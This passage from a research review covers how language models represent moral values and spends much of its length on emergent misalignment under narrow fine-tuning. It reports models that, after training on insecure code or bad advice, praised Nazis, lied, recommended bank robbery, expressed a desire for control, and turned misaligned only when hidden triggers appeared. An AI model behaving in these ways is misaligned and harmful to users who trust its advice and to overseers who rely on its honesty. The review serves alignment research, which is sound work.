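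A test on other sentences gives more reason for caution. In a larger OLMo model, Reblitz-Richardson compared directions from the original sentences with directions from a published set of moral vignettes, using a simpler method that subtracts the average neutral activation from the average moral one. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two data sets. They were usually less alike than directions for different foundations within the original data, which had an average cosine of about 0.41 by the same method.

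Reblitz-Richardson emphasizes that all six cosines between the data sets were positive, which suggests that the directions capture something beyond the particular sentences. Each foundation also had only five vignettes, so noise probably explains part of the mismatch. Even so, much of what these probes measure as "care" or "authority" may depend on how the examples were written.

The directions also didn't show the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts, in which care, fairness and liberty protect individuals while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. But six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible $p$-value was 0.10 and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Its negative result is therefore only weak evidence against the grouping.

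### Why five dimensions prove so little

The study also measured effective dimensionality, the number of principal components needed to explain at least 90% of the variance among the six directions. It was five at every layer of all three models tested. Five is the maximum possible for six directions, so this result is not strong evidence of rich moral structure by itself. The maximum is five because principal component analysis subtracts the average of the six directions from each one, which makes the resulting vectors sum to zero. Any five of them therefore determine the sixth, and together they span at most five dimensions.

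The probe directions for OLMo-2 1B had five effective dimensions even before training, when the model's weights were random and the probes were right only 51% of the time. Six random directions would almost certainly also have five effective dimensions. Finding five is therefore no evidence that the model has organized the moral foundations in any meaningful way.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that the figure of five at least rules out collapse. It does rule out six identical directions, and six that differ only along one or two lines, but it doesn't rule out a near-collapse. Suppose every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.95 and the small differences between them were unrelated. Subtracting the average would remove the large common part, and the differences would spread evenly over five dimensions, with 20% of the variance in each. Four components would explain only 80%, so the measure would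 again give five. The evidence against collapse is therefore the low cosines between the actual directions.

### Dilemmas that combine two foundations

If the model represents moral foundations separately, its representation of a dilemma might combine two of them. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of pain, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes to distinguish each pair's dilemmas from neutral text. The probes averaged 94.2% accuracy at their best layers, but with only about four test examples per pair.

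The study then measured how much of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by its two foundation directions. The average was 11.8% of the squared length, compared with 4.4% for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations and 0.1% for a random direction. Dilemmas that shared a foundation were also more alike (average cosine 0.273) than those that didn't (0.196). A dilemma about care and authority therefore seems to activate a little of what the model uses for each, in roughly equal amounts.

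Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remaining 88% represents the conflict between two moral claims. The evidence for this is thin. The dilemmas are small stories while the foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the difference between the two sets to style. Some of the remainder must also be noise, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. Stories in the same style with only one moral concern would make a better comparison. The probes also don't show which side the model would take.

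### Verdicts and kinds of content

Lu and colleagues compared statements the model supported with statements it opposed, using activations from just before it answered. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral sentences with neutral ones, without asking the model to judge them. A network could easily represent approval along one direction and subject matter along several others. If so, the difference between good and bad should lie along the same direction whichever moral standard applies, and the standard should be decodable from other directions in the activations.

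Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the raters largely agreed:

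- 80 pairs differ morally.
- 107 differ by another norm: prudence, etiquette, beauty or the quality of evidence. An example is inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip.
- 40 describe better and worse things or situations without judging anyone's conduct.

Each prompt ended in "is" or "is morally", and the model predicted the next word. Each phrase's score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "right", minus the total probability of 14 disapproving words. The difference between the scores of the two phrases in a pair measured how strongly the model's predictions favored the better version.

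The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the better and worse versions, separately for moral pairs and for pairs about other norms. The two resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. They then added the direction from half of the non-moral norm pairs to the activations for other pairs. In every model, this raised the scores of moral, non-moral and purely descriptive phrases by 40% to 240% of the usual gap. The verdict therefore seems to have a largely common direction.

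Liga and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They first used a separate set of moral pairs to find ten heads in each model that changed its moral answers. They then copied each head's output from the better version of a phrase into the worse one and measured how far the score moved. When the prompt included "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for other norms (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

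Removing the heads' influence weakened the preference by a median of 23% in moral pairs with the word "morally", and by 28% in the other norm pairs. The heads accounted for the same share of the preference in pairs about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody is judging conduct, at least without the word "morally". But more than two-thirds of the preference remained after their removal, so more specialized mechanisms could still produce much of it.

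In 81% to 92% of cases, the models also assigned the highest probability to the standard the raters had chosen when given a phrase followed by "is a matter of". Random guessing among the five standards would score 20%. In the eight smallest models, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from the activations at one layer. This weakened the preference in moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight, and had less effect or none on other pairs.

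The category direction tracks more than topic. The researchers wrote 23 twin pairs in which only the person affected changes, such as failing to fasten your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. The few per cent may also understate how much the category matters, because other layers or directions could carry the same information.

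These results fit the idea of one direction for verdicts and others for kinds of content. They don't show whether care and loyalty have separate verdict directions, because the study compared moral pairs as a whole with other norms. One could test this with the same method by computing a good-minus-bad direction for each foundation and comparing the directions. The evidence also comes mostly from single evaluative words at the end of short English phrases. When the models instead chose between two options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets of heads in only about half of the models.

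### When one kind of goodness affects another

A shared direction for approval could cause mistakes. People know that a well-written sentence can describe a terrible act, but a model that represents good writing and good acts in overlapping ways might confuse the two. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found this confusion in many models, though not all.

The researchers started with 17 descriptions of actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, the four versions mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, at different prices. The models rated the sentences for morality and for either grammar or economic value. The table shows how closely the grammar and economic ratings followed human moral ratings, and how closely they followed what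 they were supposed to measure.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Economic ratings and morality | Economic ratings and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
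| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, but Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 out of 10 for grammar. The large closed models didn't confuse morality with grammar. The economic results are harder to interpret because the models had to rate the value of a whole sentence, and a model could reasonably rate donating a kidney as worth more than the watch someone noticed at the time.

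The confusion is mostly one-way. Moral ratings barely responded to grammar or price, and their correlation with human moral ratings was above 0.9 in all of these models. The angle between two directions is the same from either side, so it can't explain this asymmetry by itself, but a much stronger moral signal could. Suppose the moral signal has a strength of 10, the grammar signal has a strength of 2, and 30% of each leaks into the other's reading. The grammar reading would be $2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5$, with 60% of it coming from the moral signal. The moral reading would be $10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 10.6$, with only about 6% coming from grammar.

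Cho and colleagues also found the overlap in the activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75. Intervening on the moral direction improved the model's ratings of grammar and raised the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other ratings. However, the intervention reversed the moral part of the activation instead of removing it, because removal had given unreliable results. A complete reversal should create an error in the opposite direction, so the improvement may depend on other layers restoring part of the moral signal.

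Most of the models rated grammar too well to have only one axis for everything good, but morality affected their ratings, so the axes can't be completely separate either. The representations seem to overlap to a degree that depends on the model. Size made little difference, but models from the same family tended to show similar amounts of confusion. The overlap was present before the models learned to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary text, where "good" describes deeds, meals and sentences alike.

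### Comparing a model's categories with people's

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, compared the activations of 23 open models with human moral judgments of 16,135 everyday actions. They split five moral foundations into opposite halves, such as care and harm, and averaged the activations for the most typical actions in each half. If the models represented these actions mainly by approval, the two averages for each foundation should have pointed in opposite directions.

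For two unit-length directions with cosine $c$, half their difference has squared length $(1 - c)/2$ and half their sum has squared length $(1 + c)/2$. The last column of the table gives $(1 - c)/2$, the share of the pair's squared length that distinguishes the good half from the bad one.

| Opposed categories | Average cosine in 23 models | Share that distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 17.5% |
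| Care and harm | 0.31 | 34.5% |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 64.5% |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 78% |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 87.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models often fail to distinguish moral opposites. For care and harm, a simpler explanation is that both involve people who are suffering or in danger, so their activations share much of the same subject matter. A model could still represent the difference clearly along a direction that makes up only a third of the total. The table shows that approval isn't always the largest part of a moral representation. Studies that look only at activations just before a verdict can easily miss this.

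The models also didn't closely match people's sense of how typical an action is of its category, for example that killing is a clearer case of harm than slapping. The correlations averaged 0.37 even at each model's best layer, and none exceeded 0.55. A linear probe predicting all ten categories at once explained at most 26% of the variance, or 34% for care and harm alone. This task was much harder than the one Reblitz-Richardson's probes did nearly perfectly, which was telling a moral sentence from a neutral one. It required predicting which category an everyday action belonged to and how strongly it belonged there.

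Part of the shortfall may also come from noise in the human data, because Li and colleagues used records with a single annotator. Without repeated ratings of the same actions, we can't tell whether 26% is far below the ceiling set by this noise or fairly close to it.

They also found that training models to give the human verdicts barely changed how the models arranged the actions internally. After standard preference training on 251,334 judgments, four models gave the human verdict about 70% to 78% of the time, but their internal similarities matched the human ones about as closely as before. So training can change verdicts a great deal without reorganizing the moral categories, as one would expect if models represent verdicts and categories largely separately.

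Another set of human categories comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has ten basic values, including benevolence, power, tradition and security. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations for each value. They collected models' answers to questions from 26,334 real conversations and used GPT-4o mini to label whether each answer expressed a given value. The direction is the average activation for answers that expressed the value minus the average for those that didn't.

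The similarities between the ten directions reproduced the relationships in Schwartz's theory. If the directions were spaced exactly evenly around a circle, two principal components would explain all the variance, because a circle fits in a plane. Each value's relationship to the others could then be described with two numbers, which is more complex than a single axis but much simpler than ten independent values. The pattern may partly reflect vocabulary, though, since answers that express related values probably use related words.

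Han and colleagues extracted a second set of directions by telling the models to prioritize each value. Both sets changed the values that the models expressed, and the two directions for each value partly overlapped. The instructed directions also contained a component that made the models follow instructions more readily in general, even in translation tasks, while those extracted without this instruction made answers more varied. A researcher who asks a model to act on a value may therefore be measuring how readily it follows instructions as well as the value.

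### What probes miss

Liga and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the five standards applied to a phrase, using only the output of the ten heads that influence verdicts. It was right 83% of the time, but the same kind of classifier did equally well on ten random heads. So being able to read a moral category from a component is poor evidence that the component does anything special with it.

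The number of directions a researcher finds also depends on the labels they choose. Six labels produce six probes, and finer labels would probably have produced more directions. Reblitz-Richardson clustered the model's activations for moral sentences without using the labels. The clusters matched the six foundations barely better than chance, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Probes trained on the labels find the foundations easily, but the foundations aren't the main way the model organizes moral text.

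Counting directions near the output can hide complexity that lies further back. Suppose a model has 100 separate detectors for things like cruelty, broken promises and wasted food, and adds up their signals to get a verdict $s$:

$$s = a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_{100}d_{100}$$

Here $d_k$ is the strength of detector $k$ and $a_k$ is its weight. If the model writes $s$ along one direction just before answering, principal component analysis at that point could find a single axis that predicts nearly every verdict. Steering along that axis would also move every verdict, because it intervenes after the signals have merged. A model with only one detector would give the same results.

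The same is true of the probes that Mazeika and colleagues used to read utilities from activations. Even the arbitrary ranking of 500 objects described earlier could be stored as 500 positions along one line. A single axis shows that a model can compare very different options on one scale, but not how many considerations determine an option's place on it.

To test whether a network has one shared moral representation or several, researchers would have to intervene before the signals for different moral foundations merge. They could remove the direction for one foundation in an early layer and check whether verdicts about that foundation weaken more than verdicts about the others. Reblitz-Richardson tried something similar and found that removing a foundation's direction mainly changed how the model continued text about that foundation. The test didn't compare this with removing random directions,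 so it can't show that the effect was specific to the direction removed. Adding that comparison would take little compute, since all the study's experiments ran on a single laptop. It would be harder to write enough varied examples for each foundation that its direction no longer depended on one set of sentences.

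## Testing whether values change together under narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can also test whether values share a representation by changing one and checking whether the others change. Suppose they fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples, to give bad medical advice. If the model's concern for patients shares a representation with its honesty and its respect for the law, those values should change too; if it is separate, only the medical answers should get worse. Unlike a probe, this test measures the model's behavior. But values can also change together for other reasons, for instance because the training has changed which character the model plays.

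### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant never mentioned the flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

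A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the behaviour spreads.

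The most informative control used nearly the same insecure code, but the users said they wanted it for teaching a security course. Broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so it seemed to depend on the assistant's apparent intent.

That contrast doesn't hold in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on each dataset and found misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The rates are low and Nadaf used a different judge, so the comparison with GPT-4o is rough. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reached 40% in a model of the same size by training it on bad advice instead of code, so the training data matter at least as much as the model.

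*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, extended the test to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of them, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. For instance, after training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests changed in the same way, so the effect doesn't require the loss of that training.

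### Rank-1 updates and a common direction

A language model's layers multiply lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. A rank-1 update changes a matrix $W$ in a very restricted way:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers that training adjusts. For an input $x$, the update adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$ to the output. The direction $b$ is the same for every input, and the single number $a \cdot x$ sets how much of it is added. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, the update has 10,240 adjustable numbers, compared with 26 million if training could change every entry freely.

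Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a rank-1 update to a single matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. They then looked for a common direction by subtracting a model's average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from several models fine-tuned in different ways made them better aligned. Directions from models with different training data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other.

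Those data sets covered medicine, finance and extreme sports, but all consisted of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with other formats. One of its data sets showed an assistant with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and contained no harmful advice.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
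|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction learned from bad medical advice is more similar to the one learned from odd musical taste than to the one learned from the same medical advice in a different format. That is hard to explain if the direction represents concern for other people. Removing a direction taken from a different model can also increase misalignment. After Olmo was trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the model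 trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the change using a sparse autoencoder, which split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment. The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their main comparison, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

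Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning that rewards bad car advice makes a malicious character more prominent, because this makes such advice more likely. The character's other habits then become more likely too. Consistent with this, some reasoning models that were rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

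However, the ten features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A single misalignment score therefore makes the behaviour look more unified than it is.

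Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as careful. The directions in which its activations differed overlapped heavily across four subjects (0.51 on a scale where random directions score below 0.001). When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

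This result doesn't settle whether a model can learn narrow bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may also produce it in other ways.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model could fit a set of bad medical answers by learning to give bad advice about medicine or by learning to give bad advice about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated in 2026 why models tend to learn the second. To force a narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) identifies as a KL-divergence loss. In outline, the training then minimizes

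$$L = L_{\text{bad medical advice}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original},\ \text{fine-tuned})$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities on questions outside medicine have moved from the original model's. It is zero if they haven't moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily any movement is penalized.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) then compares two models that both gave bad medical advice, only one of which was broadly misaligned. The comparison covers efficiency, meaning how low the training loss is for a weight update of a given size, and stability, meaning how well the solution survives small disturbances to the weights. The broadly misaligned model's general solution did better on both.

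A made-up example illustrates the efficiency measure. Suppose the original model's log-odds of giving bad medical advice are −4, a probability of 2%. One unit of weight change adds 3 to the log-odds along a general direction, but only 1 along a medicine-only direction. An update of size 2 then raises the probability to 88% along the general direction but only to 12% along the medicine-only direction, where reaching 88% would take an update of size 6. Training that starts from the original weights and reduces the loss in small steps would mostly follow the general direction.

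An efficient, stable update is also short to describe, so the result bears on whether training favours simpler values. If a solution still works when its numbers are rounded twice as coarsely, each number needs one fewer bit, which saves 10,240 bits in the rank-1 update above. The result also bears on whether training merges values or adds exceptions. "Give bad advice, but only about medicine" contains an exception, and training seems not to produce it unless something rewards it.

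But, like "be fair", "bad advice" is a short description only for a network that already has the concept. The experiment also looks at a new habit learned in a brief fine-tuning run, so it doesn't show that a model's existing values merge over a long run.

Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution without a penalty by varying the learning-rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. None of their schedules gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. However, all of these runs used low-rank updates, which may matter. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), broad misalignment in Qwen2.5 models fell almost to zero as the rank of the update rose from 1 to 64. Among coherent prose answers, it fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. Full fine-tuning on insecure code also produced very little broad misalignment.

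Small updates may therefore favour the general solution partly because they can encode few exceptions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Turner and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning on bad advice. Repeating the efficiency and stability comparison at several ranks, with both code and advice, would show how much the bias towards general solutions depends on the size of the update.

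### Values, a character or a way of answering

Even if a small update changes many of a model's values together, those values could still be complicated. Suppose a model contains two lists of fifty moral rules, one for a kind character and one for a cruel one, and a single number selects between them. Changing that number would reverse dozens of judgments at once. Each list would still take 5,000 bits to write down, and the values on it could have entirely separate representations.

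If the model instead had a single score for how good an option is, fine-tuning might reverse it. The misalignment direction should then be about the same whatever data caused it, but Li and colleagues found that it varied with the format.

A change of character fits more of the evidence, including the effect of apparent intent in GPT-4o and the persona features. Li and colleagues reject this explanation because their fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.75, while models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern (−0.08 on average). This is good evidence against a change of character that applies in every context. But a character that appears only in familiar contexts would also fade with distance, so the objection doesn't rule out personas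 altogether.

Training on a new style of answer could weaken habits that a model learned earlier, which may also explain some of the spread without involving either values or characters. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, produced a similar spread in a small network trained without any moral content. The network learned tasks such as picking an item from a sequence, and each task had two possible rules. The researchers first trained it to use one rule everywhere, then to use the other rule for one task in one domain. Its use of the second rule for that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains. Its use of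 the second rule rose by 59 to 78 points for the most closely related task and hardly changed for one quite different task.

This network has neither values nor personas, so shared computation is enough to make behaviours change together. The same mechanism may not explain why a model trained on bad car advice recommends robbing a bank, but researchers have to rule it out before attributing such changes to values.

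### Where the spread stops

Askin and colleagues also built a grid from three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a separate model on each of the twelve combinations and tested it on all twelve. In all three model families, misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

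The spread could also be lopsided. In a related experiment, one model learned to imitate a teacher model that was misaligned on medical tutoring, and another imitated a teacher misaligned on sports summaries. The first gave misaligned answers to 75% of requests for medical advice and 26% of requests for sports summaries. For the second, the rates were only 22% and 25%, respectively. Part of the difference may arise because a summary leaves less room than advice for an answer that is both coherent and harmful.

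In other cases, misalignment appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Fine-tuning on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the prompt required answers as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned after training on the educational code if the prompt contained cues from that training. The original control had therefore hidden some of the spread of misalignment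 rather than preventing it.

Similar triggers remain after inoculation prompting, a method that adds an instruction during training to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they produced activations closer to those of the training context. Similarity in activations predicted the strength of this effect better than similarity in wording.

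In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with both rank-1 and rank-32 updates. Training on about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent resistance disappeared when the answers were of similar length. Turner and colleagues had also linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight update. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn during the first round of training, but it didn't match the changes in their model's misalignment scores.

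### A table of which values move together

No published study appears to measure whether a broad set of separate values change together under narrow fine-tuning. The grid by Askin and colleagues comes closest, but its rows are subjects and tasks, and its entries all measure general misalignment. A better table would have one row and one column for each value, such as honesty, fairness, privacy, loyalty and concern for animals. For each row, researchers would train a copy of a model to act against that value, then measure every value in that copy.

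The measurements should use choices in which only one value is at stake and both options are equally easy to state. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the fall in the log-odds of respecting value $j$ after training against value $i$, and let $C_{ij}$ be the fall after training on the same prompts with ordinary answers of similar length. Each entry is then

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\Delta_{ij} - C_{ij}}{\Delta_{ii} - C_{ii}}$$

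Suppose training against honesty lowers the log-odds of an honest choice by 4.2, and the control lowers them by 0.2. If the log-odds of a fair choice fall by 1.5 with the training and 0.3 with the control, the entry for honesty's effect on fairness is (1.5 − 0.3)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.3. Every entry on the diagonal is 1, and an off-diagonal entry near 0 means the second value barely changed relative to the control.

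A control trained on harmless data is essential. When Nadaf trained a model on bad data from four subjects, the log-probability of misaligned answers to other questions rose by 128 units, but harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115. Without the control, about 90% of the rise would have been mistaken for a change in values. The table also needs both directions for each pair, because the effects can differ. In another of Nadaf's tests, training on bad financial advice moved the medical measure by 51 units, while training on bad medical advice moved the financial measure by only 11.

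To summarize the table, one could calculate an effective number of independently moving values from its singular values $s_k$, which measure how strongly the table stretches its main directions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k s_k\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

For ten values, this gives 10 if each moves alone and 1 if all move equally. If every off-diagonal entry is 0.5, it gives about 3.1. Random error would raise the number, so each training run would need to be repeated several times.

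The training examples for each value should also come in several formats, such as advice, code and stories, and the tests should include formats the model hasn't trained on. If honesty and fairness move together only when the training and test formats match, the model has probably changed how it answers rather than what it favours. Every test should be run both with and without cues from the training data, because a value may change only when those cues are present, and a test without them would then put a zero in the table.

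It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning changed a model's values or gave it a new character. One approach is to train against a value in a way that suggests a character with an unusual mixture of values. For example, a model could be trained to recommend stealing from the rich, with no mention of what happens to the money. If this lowered a single score for goodness, the model should also become less generous. If the model became more generous, it more likely adopted a Robin Hood character. Reduced generosity would be less conclusive, because the model could also have adopted the character of an ordinary thief.

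The experiment would need a modest amount of computing. Covering ten values in three formats, with a control for each combination and three repetitions, would take 180 training runs. Askin and colleagues' runs each took 20 to 75 minutes on one graphics processor, so 180 would take 60 to 225 hours of processor time, plus the testing. Writing choices that isolate one value would probably take much longer.
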